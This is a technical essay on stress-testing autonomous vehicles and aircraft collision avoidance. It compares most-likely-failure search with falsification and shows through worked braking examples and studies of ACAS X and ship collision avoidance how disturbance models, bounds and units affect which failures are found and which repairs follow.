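An engineer who replays the corner run will prefer the filter, because it recovers 3 metres and the extra metre recovers only 1. Replaying the most likely failure will lead an engineer to prefer the extra metre, because the filter doesn't act on a sensor error of 1.44. Under the disturbance model, the extra metre is the better repair because it prevents three times as many collisions as the filter. It also makes severe collisions less likely, with a probability of falling at least 5 metres short of about 0.00016, compared with about 0.00020 for the filter.

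The filter is justified only if there is reason to doubt the disturbance model. If the sensor sometimes fails outright, large errors will be more common than a normal distribution predicts, and the filter will prevent more collisions than the table shows.

The most likely failure can also mislead an engineer who treats it as a test to pass. Ten centimetres of extra following distance would make that run safe, but the collision probability would only fall from 0.0082 to 0.0078. The new most likely failure would be 2.42 standard deviations from the expected conditions, up from 2.4. In a system with many failure regions, like the one with 101 disturbances, the other regions would also remain.

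### What the stress tests of ACAS X found

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X during its development and published the full results in 2020. Their search found 18 near mid-air collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 in 100 three-aircraft encounters, although it had only half as many rounds for the three-aircraft encounters. These figures are not accident rates, because the starting positions put the aircraft on course for a conflict and the search steered the pilots towards a collision.

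They grouped the collisions by hand:

| Aircraft | What happened | Comment by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had told a pilot to climb but before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft | A reversed instruction came too late to help |
| Two | One aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast | Very unlikely in operation |
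| Two | A pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the instruction | ACAS X resolves most such cases, unless the manoeuvre is very aggressive |
| Two | One of two level aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other as they were about to pass | Too little time left for any system to help |
| Three | All three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages | Very rare but important |
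| Three | One aircraft had to avoid a second from below and a third from above | Unclear whether a good solution exists |

Few of the collisions had a single cause. In the altitude-crossing example, the two aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time, and one of them had changed its vertical speed twice before it received an instruction. The most likely failure in the braking example also combines several moderate disturbances.

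Of the findings, the coordination fault has the clearest use for a designer. When ACAS X tells one pilot to climb, it sends a message to the other aircraft so that their systems don't choose the same direction. These messages pass between pairs of aircraft, so with three aircraft, one can receive conflicting messages from the other two. That aircraft normally stays level while the others fly around it. In the encounters that the search found, all three received conflicting messages, and the system told them all to hold the same vertical speed. They followed the instruction and closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation.

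The ACAS X developers told Lee and colleagues that they already knew about this fault and that they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The search had therefore rediscovered a real defect using only a software binary, which is good evidence that it can find faults in logic. The result is weaker evidence for searching by likelihood, because the fault lies in the coordination rules. Any run that triggers the fault exposes it, however unlikely the run, so a falsification tool might have found it too.

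The likelihood objective also didn't keep unlikely scenarios out of the results. The search fixed the starting positions of each encounter and looked for the most likely way for it to end badly, which could still be unlikely.

Intervening earlier might prevent collisions caused by sudden vertical manoeuvres, but it would also cause more needless alerts. Lee and colleagues judged such manoeuvres too rare to justify much change. They thought the manoeuvres were even rarer than the disturbance model predicted, because real pilots get an earlier warning about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out. They also searched for encounters that end in a collision under one system but not the other, and found 28 under ACAS X and 39 under TCAS. They linked some of the 28 to ACAS X alerting later, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts.

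Lee and colleagues gave their results to the development team to guide its work and help it assess the remaining risk. The encounters they describe show what the team could learn, but the researchers do not link any design change to a particular run.

### Testing again after a change

Engineers who change a system usually want to rerun the old failure on the new version. Falsification tools make this easy because the counterexample is an input signal that they can feed to any version. Saving only the random seeds is less reliable. In the aircraft simulator, a pilot's next move depends partly on the current situation, so if the repaired system gives a different instruction, the same seeds can make the pilot fly differently. To test the repaired system against the same disturbances, an engineer has to store the disturbances themselves.

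Repeating the whole search can mislead too, as it could in the ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues. Their agent steers two ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each, with a limit on how sharply they may turn. The third ship, the one under test, has a simple collision avoidance system that slows it down and turns it right by a fixed angle. The system reacts only to whichever ship poses the highest risk at the time, a weakness the researchers knew about before they started. The agent caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic cases it had trained on. The study didn't test a version that considers both ships at once, so we can't tell from its results how many of the 68 collisions the weakness caused.

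Next, the researchers made the system turn left instead of right. The same agent then caused a collision in only 19 cases, almost three quarters fewer than before. After retraining on a mixture of both versions, the agent caused collisions in 55 cases with each. Most of the apparent improvement arose because the original agent had learned to exploit the right turn. Sitorus and colleagues propose a cycle in which engineers test a system, improve it, retrain the agent and test again. Retraining is the slow step, since the original training took more than five days on 64 processor cores.

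Their results also show that an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no collision is possible. They trained three kinds of agent on the same 100 cases, one with a memory of earlier observations and two without. In one case the third ship was much faster than the other two, and two of the agents found no collision. The remaining agent found one by approaching at a wide angle and then turning sharply. In two other cases no agent succeeded, and the researchers could explain why. In one of them, one attacking ship started too far away and the other was too slow. That explanation, based on speeds and distances, is stronger evidence that no collision was possible than the three failed searches are.

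Lee and colleagues could not say why their search found no collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters. They write that a collision may have been impossible from those starting positions, or that the search may have missed it.

In principle, a search for the lowest robustness can prove that no failure exists within the input bounds. If the bounds in the braking example were |b| ≤ 1 and |a| ≤ 4, the lowest gap would be 12 − 3 − 8 = 1 metre. The formula is linear, so the minimum must lie at a corner of the bounds, and no pair within them can cause a collision. With a black-box simulator, however, the tester rarely knows whether the search has reached the minimum. A search for the most likely failure cannot give such a proof in this example, because the normal distribution gives every sensor error some density, however large the error. A collision therefore always exists, and a search that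 finds none has missed it.

### Planning around sampled failures

Generated failures can also help a car plan while it is driving. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, built a planner for a car that crosses a four-way junction while another vehicle approaches. The car's sensor measures the other vehicle's position and speed inaccurately. A diffusion model generates sensor errors that would lead to a collision from the current situation. This model needs 1,000 steps for each sample, which is too slow for driving, so they trained a second model to produce similar samples in one step.

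At each decision, the planner draws a batch of these errors and simulates where the two vehicles would go. It then chooses the accelerations that keep the car as far as possible from the other vehicle's nearest position in any sample. Close to the junction, where the model can't produce new samples, the planner reuses the last batch and picks the most cautious action that fits the sensor readings.

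Wang and colleagues argue that a broad range of failures prepares a car better than the few worst-case errors used in earlier work. But when they trained one model for all four roads, failures involving vehicles from the north dominated the training data and the model missed the other failures, so they trained a separate model for each road.

In the reported results, the new planner had fewer collisions and late arrivals than the Intelligent Driver Model, which doesn't anticipate failures. The comparison therefore supports planning with failure samples in general, but it can't show that a varied set works better than the single worst case or the most likely failure. The failure samples also came from a car driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, and the new planner may fail in different ways.

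### What would show that one kind leads to better repairs

Koren and colleagues give two reasons to look for the most likely failure, one of which is to uncover failures so that engineers can fix them. An experiment could test whether the most likely failure leads to better repairs than other counterexamples. Researchers would start with several copies of one faulty controller and repair each with a different kind of counterexample: the lowest-robustness failure, the first violation found, the most likely failure, or a sample from the failure distribution. Every copy would get the same number of simulations. An automatic procedure, such as retraining the controller on the failures, would do the repairs so that engineers' skill didn't affect the result.

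The choice of score could decide in advance which method wins. Measuring failure probability under the disturbance model that guided the search favours the most likely failure, while measuring the lowest robustness within the input bounds favours falsification. The two repairs to the braking controller swap ranks depending on which of these scores is used. A fairer score would be the failure rate under disturbances from a separate set of recordings that none of the searches had used. The researchers would also have to count side effects such as unnecessary alerts and, given what happened with the ships, train any searching agent afresh on each repaired controller.

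A tester would need nearly 20,000 random runs of each version to distinguish the filter's effect from that of the extra metre by three standard errors. If collisions were a hundred times rarer, the tester would need about a hundred times as many runs.

Neither the aircraft study nor the ship study makes this comparison. Lee and colleagues report failures to a design team, and Sitorus and colleagues swap one avoidance rule for another without claiming that either is a repair. Wang and colleagues measure an improved controller, but compare it only with one that ignores failures. None of these studies tests the claim that likelier failures lead to better repairs.

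## How far the most likely failure depends on the disturbance model

Repairing the most likely failures first makes sense only if the disturbance model gets their likelihoods roughly right. Recordings contain few of the rare disturbances that cause failures, and experts have seen few of them. In the braking example, a tester can vary one assumption at a time and work out exactly how an error in it would change the most likely failure.

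### The spread of each disturbance

The original model gives the sensor error b a standard deviation of 1 and the lead car's extra braking a a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the second figure is uncertain and call it σ. The calculation that found the nearest failure before now gives

b = 36 / (9 + 4σ²), a = 24σ² / (9 + 4σ²),

at a distance of 12 / √(9 + 4σ²) standard deviations from the expected conditions.

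| Standard deviation of a | Most likely failure: b | Most likely failure: a | Distance | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 1.85 | 3.33 | 0.00044 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.0023 |
| 2 (original) | 1.44 | 3.84 | 2.4 | 0.0082 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.79 | 0.037 |

If lead cars vary half as much as the tester assumed, the collision probability falls to about a nineteenth of its original value. Sensor error also becomes the main cause of the most likely collision, accounting for 8.3 of the 12 metres lost from the gap, compared with 4.3 under the original model.

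Changing the standard deviation of a to 1 changes which repair is better. Under the original model, one extra metre of following distance reduced the probability of failure more than the sensor filter did. With the new standard deviation, the filter reduces it to about 0.00005 and the extra metre only to 0.00016. In both cases the most likely failure points to the better repair, but only if the tester uses the correct standard deviation.

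An error that scales all the standard deviations equally affects the most likely failure less than it affects the probability of failure. If both standard deviations are 10% larger or 10% smaller than in the model, the most likely collision stays at b = 1.44 and a = 3.84, because it depends only on their ratio. The collision probability, however, is 0.015 with the larger values and 0.0038 with the smaller ones. An error of 10% is typical when a tester estimates a standard deviation from 50 recordings. The probabilities of rarer failures are more sensitive to such errors. For a failure 5 standard deviations away, standard deviations 10% larger raise the probability from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

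### The tails

A normal distribution makes large disturbances extremely rare, and real disturbances may not follow it. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails because its density falls exponentially with the size of the disturbance rather than with the square of the size.

Suppose b and a keep their standard deviations of 1 and 2 but follow Laplace distributions. The log-density of a pair is then a constant minus 1.41|b| minus 0.71|a|. Reducing the gap by one metre takes either an extra third of a metre per second of sensor error, which lowers the log-density by 0.47, or an extra half a metre per second squared of braking by the lead car, which lowers it by 0.35. These decreases stay the same however large the disturbance gets, so the most likely failure involves braking alone, at b = 0 and a = 6.

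Under the normal model, each further metre of disturbance lowers the log-likelihood by more than the last, so the most likely failure splits the deviation between the two disturbances. With heavier tails, one extreme disturbance replaces the two moderate ones. An engineer who looks only at the failure found under heavier tails would leave the sensor unchanged.

The probability of a collision changes much less, rising from 0.0082 to 0.014. Collisions that involve the sensor also remain common, since the pair b = 2, a = 3 has about half the density of the most likely failure. Looking only at the most likely failure therefore makes the effect of the change in the tails seem larger than it is.

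The Laplace model's most likely collision can also change abruptly with a small change in the standard deviation of a. If that standard deviation is slightly above 1.5, the most likely collision involves only extra braking, at a = 6. If it is slightly below 1.5, the most likely collision involves only sensor error, at b = 4. The normal model's most likely collision stays near a = 3 and b = 2 in both cases.

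For rarer failures, the tails of the disturbance model also strongly affect their probability. If the gap without disturbances were 24 metres instead of 12, the collision probability would be 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ under the normal model and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ under the Laplace model, nearly 300 times as high.

### Errors that persist over time

Most simulations have a disturbance at every time step, so the tester also has to say how the disturbance at one step relates to the disturbance at the next. Suppose a system takes 25 sensor readings, each with an error of standard deviation 1, and fails if the errors add up to 15 or more.

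| How the errors are related | Most likely failure | Standard deviation of the sum | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6 at every step | 5 | 0.00135 |
| Correlation fades over about five steps | 0.39 at the ends, rising to 0.70 in the middle | 16.2 | 0.18 |
| The same error at every step | 0.6 at every step | 25 | 0.27 |

Independent errors mostly cancel out, but a miscalibrated sensor that reads low by the same amount each time gives errors that never cancel, so the same total error is about 200 times more likely. The most likely failure is a constant error of 0.6 in both cases. An engineer who replays it cannot tell from the trajectory whether to expect a failure in one run out of four, as with the miscalibrated sensor, or one in 740, as with independent errors.

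Lee and colleagues treat disturbances as independent given the state, so unless the state includes the persistence of a sensor error, the search will underestimate the likelihood of failures that a constant error causes. In the example, the constant error of 0.6 lies 3 standard deviations from the expected run if the errors are independent, so a failure that needed a single reading to be wrong by 2.9 would rank as more likely.

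*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses both kinds of model. Its method searches for a short signal temporal logic (STL) description of disturbances that make a car fail, giving preference to descriptions whose failures are likely. In one scenario, the car turns left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. Every 0.18 seconds, the oncoming vehicle does nothing unusual with probability 0.976. It speeds up moderately or slows down moderately with probability 0.01 each. The other four actions have probability 0.001 each: it accelerates hard, brakes hard, switches its turn signal or changes whether it will turn.

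The model draws each disturbance independently. If each slowdown lasts one step, about half a second of moderate slowing takes three slowdowns in a row, which has a probability of one in a million. Changing the intention to turn takes a single draw and is a thousand times more likely. Real drivers who begin to brake usually keep braking, so the model makes gradual behaviour look much less likely than a sudden change of intention.

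The other scenario, a pedestrian crossing, uses a Gaussian process, a distribution over whole trajectories in which values close together in time are strongly correlated. A length parameter sets how quickly the correlation fades. The middle row of the table uses such a model with a length of five steps. Because the independent draws and the Gaussian process belong to different scenarios, comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of the disturbance model.

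### The choice of variable

Probability density depends on the variable used to describe a disturbance, as the reaction-time example showed, so changing that variable can change the most likely failure even if each disturbance occurs just as often as before. Suppose another driver responds after e^z times the usual delay and the sensor error is b, where z and b are both standard normal variables. The system fails when z + b reaches 3.

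| Variable over which the tester takes the density | Most likely failure: z | Most likely failure: b | Delay compared with the usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 times |
| Delay, e^z | 1 | 2 | 2.7 times |
| Speed of response, e^−z | 2 | 1 | 7.4 times |

At long delays, one unit of delay covers only a narrow range of z and has little probability, so the search avoids them. If the tester records the speed of response instead, the effect reverses. The failure probability is 0.017 in all three rows.

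The three models assign the same probability to every event, so more data cannot show which row is right. Structural engineers have a rule of transforming every input to a standard normal variable, which gives the first row. This rule is a convention, but it lets two testers with the same distributions get the same answer.

The choice of units can also change which failure is most likely, because simulations usually stop at the failure and runs therefore differ in length. Suppose a position error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. Its highest density is 0.08 per centimetre, or 8 per metre. In centimetres, each further step multiplies the product of the densities by at most 0.08, so a search that maximises the product favours runs that end early. In metres, each undisturbed step multiplies the product by 8, so the search can raise its score by postponing the collision.

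A tester can avoid this by subtracting the highest possible log-density from the reward at every step. An undisturbed step then scores 0 whatever units the disturbance is measured in, and every disturbance lowers the score.

### Input bounds are a model too

Falsification uses no probabilities, but its input bounds are also assumptions about the environment. Within the bounds |b| ≤ 1 and |a| ≤ 4, the braking car cannot collide, yet the original normal model gives a collision probability of 0.8%. Under that model, about 35% of manoeuvres lie outside the bounds, including every collision. A proof of safety within the bounds is correct but does not cover those manoeuvres.

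Bounds treat a disturbance just outside them as impossible. Bounds 9% wider would allow a collision, at b = 1.09 and a = 4.36. The result "no violation" is therefore as sensitive to a bound as the most likely failure is to a standard deviation, and a search that returns only this result does not show how close the bounds were to allowing a collision.

Bounding each error separately also allows the errors to follow any pattern over time. If each of the 25 sensor readings may be wrong by up to 0.5, the errors can't add up to the 15 needed for a failure, and the system looks safe. If each may be wrong by up to 1, the search can set all 25 errors to 1 and reach 25. But if the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, a run has only about 7 chances in 100,000 of staying within ±1 at every step. The ±1 bounds therefore exclude nearly all ordinary runs but include a constant bias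 that independent errors would almost never produce.

The way a tool describes its inputs adds another assumption. When the competition lets a tool change the throttle only every few seconds, the rule assumes the driver holds the pedal steady in between, so no search under it can test a brief press of the pedal.

To rescale the signals in a robustness score, the tester also has to guess their ranges, which Corso and colleagues point out may not be known beforehand.

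One advantage of bounds over densities is that the lowest robustness within the bounds is the same whether the tester uses z or the delay e^z, because a limit on one converts directly into a limit on the other.

### What the ACAS X simulator assumed

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues used an encounter model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data. It supplied the starting positions and the way pilots fly when the system gives them no instruction.

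The simulated sensors had no noise, and pilots always complied with an instruction, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after each later one. The search could vary only how the pilots flew before an instruction and during the delay, and how they turned or changed speed while obeying it.

A component without randomness in effect has a disturbance model that puts all its probability on one value. The simulator gives zero probability to a near mid-air collision caused by a pilot ignoring an instruction, so no search in it can find one. Lee and colleagues say they may consider random models of sensors, aircraft dynamics and pilot response in future.

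The missing warnings about nearby traffic have the opposite effect, because without them the simulated pilots make sudden manoeuvres too often. Since the errors go in both directions, nobody can tell from the simulator alone whether its estimate of the danger is too high or too low.

Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near mid-air collision. They describe it as an unnormalised measure of likelihood, so it is not a chance of one in 200 million billion. Its value depends on the units. If the density includes one acceleration per second, in feet, over the 36 seconds of the encounter, switching to metres would multiply it by about 3.8 × 10¹⁸, giving the same encounter a density of about 20.

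Comparing densities between encounters is no more reliable. An encounter with a high turn rate has a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, 12 times that of the 36-second encounter, but it lasted 48 seconds. The same change of units would multiply the ratio between the two densities by about 1.6 million. Lee and colleagues also describe three near mid-air collisions that occurred under ACAS X but not under TCAS, with densities from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. They judged all such cases to be rare in operation.

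The densities also leave out how likely the starting positions are, because the search begins from a fixed start. One of those three collisions has a density of 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹, but Lee and colleagues were unsure how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

The three-aircraft simulations used a different starting model, the Star model. It places the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for the centre, and draws their speeds, altitudes and climb rates uniformly from preset ranges. The failure with conflicting coordination messages came from this model and has a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. This is much higher than the density of most two-aircraft failures, but it doesn't include the chance that three aircraft converge on one point.

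Lee and colleagues also attribute a change in the kinds of failure they found to their use of the Star model. Their search with three aircraft found no failures related to high turn rates, although their search with two aircraft had. The number of aircraft changed at the same time as the model, so the comparison does not isolate the model's effect.

### Scores that stand in for a density

Some studies replace the log-density with a score that is easier to handle, and that score then acts as a disturbance model. In their pedestrian crossing example, Koren and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance for both the pedestrian's movements and the sensor noise.

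Subtracting that distance at each step is equivalent to assuming a density that falls exponentially with distance, so it has the same effect as the Laplace model's heavier tails. In the example with 25 sensor readings, the agent receives the same total penalty for an error of 0.6 standard deviations at every step as for a single error of 15.

The penalty on abrupt changes of course in the ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues likewise reflects an assumption that ships tend to hold their course. The penalty's weight determines how strongly the search favors steady courses. Comparing the simulated courses with recorded ship tracks could show whether that weight is realistic.

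Under a worst-case noise model, like the one Warner and colleagues use for trucks, the most likely collision may not be the most likely one in real operation.

### Allowing for an unknown model

A tester who doesn't trust any single model can compute results for a family of models, called an *ambiguity set*. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) motivates this with the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries. So few failed very early or very late that the data hardly constrain the probability of an early failure. The paper treats the choice of set as a modelling decision, since it determines which kind of change in the tails an estimate is tested against.

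*Model Calibration via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) measures how much the estimated failure probability can depend on the assumed input distribution. It addresses a challenge problem from NASA's Langley Research Center, in which a design has to meet several requirements and the distribution of its inputs is uncertain. The method runs simulations on sampled inputs and weights the samples, with each set of weights representing a possible input distribution. It then looks for the weights consistent with the data that minimize or maximize the weighted share of failures, and does the same over the range of some fixed but unknown parameters.

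The same evidence was compatible with failure probabilities of 0 to 0.62, 0 to 0.73 and 0 to 0.53 for three separate requirements, and with a 0 to 0.82 probability of breaking at least one requirement. A tester who had picked one of these models would have reported a single probability, with no sign of how wide the range was.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) computes the highest failure probability among all models close to a given one. It measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For example, shifting every value by 0.1 standard deviations gives a distribution 0.1 standard deviations from the original.

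In the worst model in the set, runs that narrowly avoid failure move just far enough to fail. The nearest runs move first because they use the least of the permitted distance, and others follow until none of it is left. The worst-case probability of failure therefore equals the original probability that a run is within some distance u of a failure.

In the braking example, failures begin 2.4 standard deviations from the expected conditions. If the permitted distance is 0.1, u is about 0.74, so the enlarged region begins at 1.66 standard deviations. Its probability is 0.048, about six times the original 0.0082. A plain shift of 0.1 towards failure would raise the probability only to 0.011.

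The gap between the normal and worst-case probabilities widens for rare failures. When the nearest failure is r standard deviations away, the normal probability falls exponentially with r², but Ahn and colleagues prove that the worst case falls no faster than about 1/r². To see roughly why, suppose failures begin 5 standard deviations away. Moving 0.04% of all runs that far gives an average squared distance of 0.0004 × 25 = 0.01, the most that a radius of 0.1 allows. The worst-case probability is therefore at least 0.0004, more than a thousand times the 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ that the normal model gives.

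This worst case is often too pessimistic because it turns every run in a strip of near misses into a collision in which the cars just touch, and hardly any natural process would do that. The efficient sampling method that Ahn and colleagues propose also relies on a normal starting model and a convex failure region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two failures is also a failure. The failure region in the braking example is convex, but adding the fault at b ≤ −2 makes it non-convex because a safe region separates the two kinds of collision.

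These methods bound a failure probability, and they don't carry over to the most likely failure. Suppose that once in a million manoeuvres the sensor sticks at an error of exactly 4 metres per second. This changes the collision probability by less than one in a million, and the new model is only about 0.004 from the old one in Wasserstein distance. But a single value that occurs with positive probability has infinite density, so the most likely failure becomes b = 4 with no extra braking. A similar change can make any failing trajectory the most likely one, so two models can be arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance and still have completely different most likely failures.

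A narrower family of disturbance models gives a more useful answer. If the tester is sure that the disturbances are normal and independent, and that the standard deviation of a is between 1 and 3, the most likely collision lies between the first and last rows of the table of spreads. Both disturbances contribute throughout this range, so tests that combine them are worthwhile, although the tester still can't tell which of the two matters more.

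### Checks a tester can run

Some checks need no new simulations. A tester who has saved the disturbances from each failing run can compute their densities under other models and rank the failures again. The tester can also reweight random runs, as in importance sampling, to re-estimate the failure probability. Reweighting works well when the new model is narrower than the old one, but when the new model has heavier tails, a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

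Rescoring doesn't find failures that the search never visited. With a standard deviation of 1 for a, rescoring shows that the old most likely collision, at b = 1.44, is 4.1 standard deviations away and no longer likely. But the new most likely collision, at b = 3.33, was never in the list. The tester therefore has to search again under each alternative model, and can save time by starting from the old failures.

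Recorded sensor errors can help engineers choose between a normal and a Laplace model, whose tails differ. Out of 100 errors, the normal model predicts 0.3 beyond three standard deviations and the Laplace model 1.4, so a count of zero or one is plausible under either. Out of 1,000 errors, the predictions are about 3 and 14, so the count can usually distinguish the models. A sample of that size will almost never include a fault that occurs once in a million readings, so engineers have to add such faults to the model from their knowledge of the hardware.

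Testing the effect of persistent errors takes few simulation runs. The tester applies the same error at every step and looks for the smallest constant error that makes the system fail. In the 25-reading example, repeatedly halving the interval between a safe value and a failing one finds this error, 0.6, to within 0.03 in about seven runs. If the sensor's calibration allows a constant error that large, a model with independent errors misrepresents the risk.

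To check the effect of units, the tester can rerun the search in centimetres instead of metres, or subtract the highest log-density at each step, and see whether the same failure is still the most likely. A falsification search needs a similar test of its bounds. If it finds no violation, the tester can widen all the bounds by a common factor until one appears, and report that factor with the result. For the bounds |b| ≤ 1 and |a| ≤ 4, the factor is 1.09.

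A tester can also ask how far the disturbance model can be wrong before the verdict on a failure probability changes. Suppose a collision probability of up to 3% is acceptable in the braking example. The normal model gives 0.8%, but the highest probability under any model within a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.05 is 3%. This analysis therefore guarantees the verdict only if the tester can show that the real disturbances are closer to the normal model than that.

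## When implausible failures mislead and when they inform

Improving the disturbance model changes which failures rank as likely, but an engineer still has to decide what to do with a failure that looks absurd, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. A tester who ranks failures by likelihood may want to discard it, while a tester who uses falsification can reply that it still refutes the requirement. Part of this disagreement comes from the word "implausible", which can mean four different things.

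To illustrate, we add two made-up facts to the braking example, where the smallest gap is g = 12 − 3b − 2a. First, tyre grip stops the lead car from braking more than 6 metres per second squared harder than expected. Second, in every run, the best possible controller would leave a gap 5 metres larger than the present controller does.

| Kind of implausible failure | Braking example | How a tester can recognise it |
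|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | a = 8, which exceeds the grip of the tyres | Check it against the physics |
| Possible but very rare | b = 4, a = 0, about 170 times less likely than the most likely failure | Compute its density under the disturbance model |
| Unavoidable by any controller | b = 3, a = 6, where the gap is −9 and the best controller would still reach −4 | Replay it with the best possible controller |
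| Artefact of the simulator | A collision that disappears when the simulator takes shorter time steps | Repeat it in a better simulator or on a test track |

Impossible crashes and artefacts can't happen in service, so a tester should remove them by correcting the bounds or the simulator. Rare crashes and unavoidable ones can happen. A failure may be of more than one kind; for example, the crash at the corner b = 3, a = 6 is both rare and unavoidable.

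Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on the run's starting conditions. With 4 more metres of following distance, the best controller would barely prevent a collision in the corner run. A designer can therefore prevent this crash by increasing the following distance, but not by changing the braking software alone.

Ranking failures by likelihood filters out only the rare ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the sensor noise. With the usual reward, it returned 25 failures, all caused by a pedestrian. In these runs the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then walked too close to it. The car could not have avoided these failures, but they ranked as likely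 because walking towards a stopped car takes no extreme disturbance.

### How they mislead

Those 25 failures give an engineer nothing to repair in the car. The search also used its whole budget on them, so the engineer learns nothing about faults elsewhere.

Searches tend to return trivial crashes because these are easy to find. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chase on a grid, where the system under test must stay away from a pursuer for a set time. If the pursuer may jump to any square, it wins by landing on the system, and the tester learns nothing about how well the system evades pursuit.

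Trivial crashes also distort comparisons between search tools, because a tool can score higher on collisions per hour by finding many of them. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) compares three tools that steer two other vehicles to make a simulated car collide. PAFOT, a genetic algorithm, found 179 collisions per simulated hour on average, while the paper's own tool, which uses two language models, found 136. But a few runs with very high counts helped raise PAFOT's average. Ghazal and colleagues suggest that in those runs PAFOT placed another vehicle right next to the car, which produced a burst of nearly instant collisions.

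Implausible failures can also push designers towards excessive caution. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) compares opponents that drive with different degrees of aggression. The most hostile one caused 1,392 collisions, which the study calls unreasonable in real traffic. It warns that such an opponent makes safe situations look extremely dangerous, which suggests weaknesses the tested car doesn't have.

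In the braking example, avoiding a collision in the corner run takes 9 extra metres. The first 3 lower the collision probability from 0.0082 to 0.0013. The other 6 can lower it by at most another 0.0013, and they take up road space in every manoeuvre.

Artefacts can hide failures as well as create them. *ICSFuzz* (2024) found that the collision detectors in driving simulators sometimes fail to report a collision. A search that relies on such a detector will score those crashes as safe runs.

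Tests with real vehicles catch some of these errors. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) repeated seven simulated test cases on a test track. Some runs broke the safety requirement without coming close to a collision. Because the car was long and narrow, a run could break the requirement while a pedestrian approaching from the side was still well clear of the car. The fault was in the requirement, so a better simulator would not have fixed it.

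### What they can reveal

A rare input may expose a fault that common inputs also trigger. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) describes a test of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in which the car hit a traffic cone standing on a solid double yellow line. Few roads have a cone there, but the replay showed that Apollo had planned a path across the line into the opposite lane because it didn't check the type of lane boundary. The missing check matters wherever a car must not cross the line beside it, so this fault, like the three-aircraft coordination fault in ACAS X, was worth finding through an unlikely run.

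An engineer can find out how much such a fault matters by keeping the faulty step and making everything else as ordinary as possible. Suppose the braking controller has its second fault and ignores sensor readings that are far too high. A falsification search might return a collision at b = −3, a = 6, where the disturbance is 4.24 standard deviations from normal. The engineer sees in the log that the controller rejected the sensor reading, looks for the smallest disturbance that makes it do so, and finds b = −2 with a = 0. That disturbance is about 1,100 times as likely as the one in the collision, and readings at least that wrong occur in about one manoeuvre in 44.

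Probability is also no longer a good guide when someone causes the disturbance deliberately. A driver who wants to cause a collision can brake as hard as the tyres allow. Under the disturbance model, lead cars brake 6 metres per second squared harder than expected in about one in 740 manoeuvres, but an attacker can do so every time.

The right calculation then uses the worst case for what the attacker controls and probabilities for the rest. If the attacker controls only the lead car, a is 6 and the gap is −3b, so the cars collide whenever the sensor reads too low. This raises the collision probability from 0.8% to 50%. If tyre grip limited a to 4, the probability would be 9%. An attacker who can also corrupt the sensor can always produce the corner where the gap is −9, so the tester should base the bound on sensor error on what the attacker's equipment can do.

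The choice of repair also changes. If an attacker controls only the lead car, one extra metre of following distance reduces the collision probability from 50% to 37%, while the sensor filter doesn't reduce it.

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which researchers trained opponents to attack another learned player using only legal actions.

Extreme cases can also stand in for many milder ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) treats a test case as more critical than another if the car ahead is closer and slower and the car arriving from another road is closer and faster. A driving policy that is safe in the more critical case is then also safe in the less critical one. In the braking example, a controller that is safe in the corner run is safe for every pair of b and a within the bounds, because the gap only shrinks as b and a grow.

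The second fault is an exception to this rule because it appears when the sensor reads too high. A controller that reacts to its surroundings may also behave differently in the milder case, so passing the hardest test doesn't guarantee that it will pass easier ones.

Finally, an error in the disturbance model can make a likely failure look implausible. For example, if the real disturbances have heavier tails than the normal model, the collision caused by braking alone is more likely than the model predicts.

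### Rules for the simulated opponent

Qin and colleagues remove trivial crashes by giving the opponent a requirement too. They write requirements for the opponent and the system under test in temporal logic, and search for runs in which the opponent meets its requirement and the system violates its own. On the grid, the opponent may move at most one square per step in each direction. On a highway, the lead car must follow traffic laws and may not drive backwards. They train the opponent with reinforcement learning, using rewards computed from the formulas.

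This filter excludes impossible behaviour cleanly, because a cap on the opponent's speed is easy to state and check. But requiring the opponent to obey traffic laws would also exclude realistic behaviour, because real drivers break them. A test in which the opponent never runs a red light can't show how the car reacts to a driver who does.

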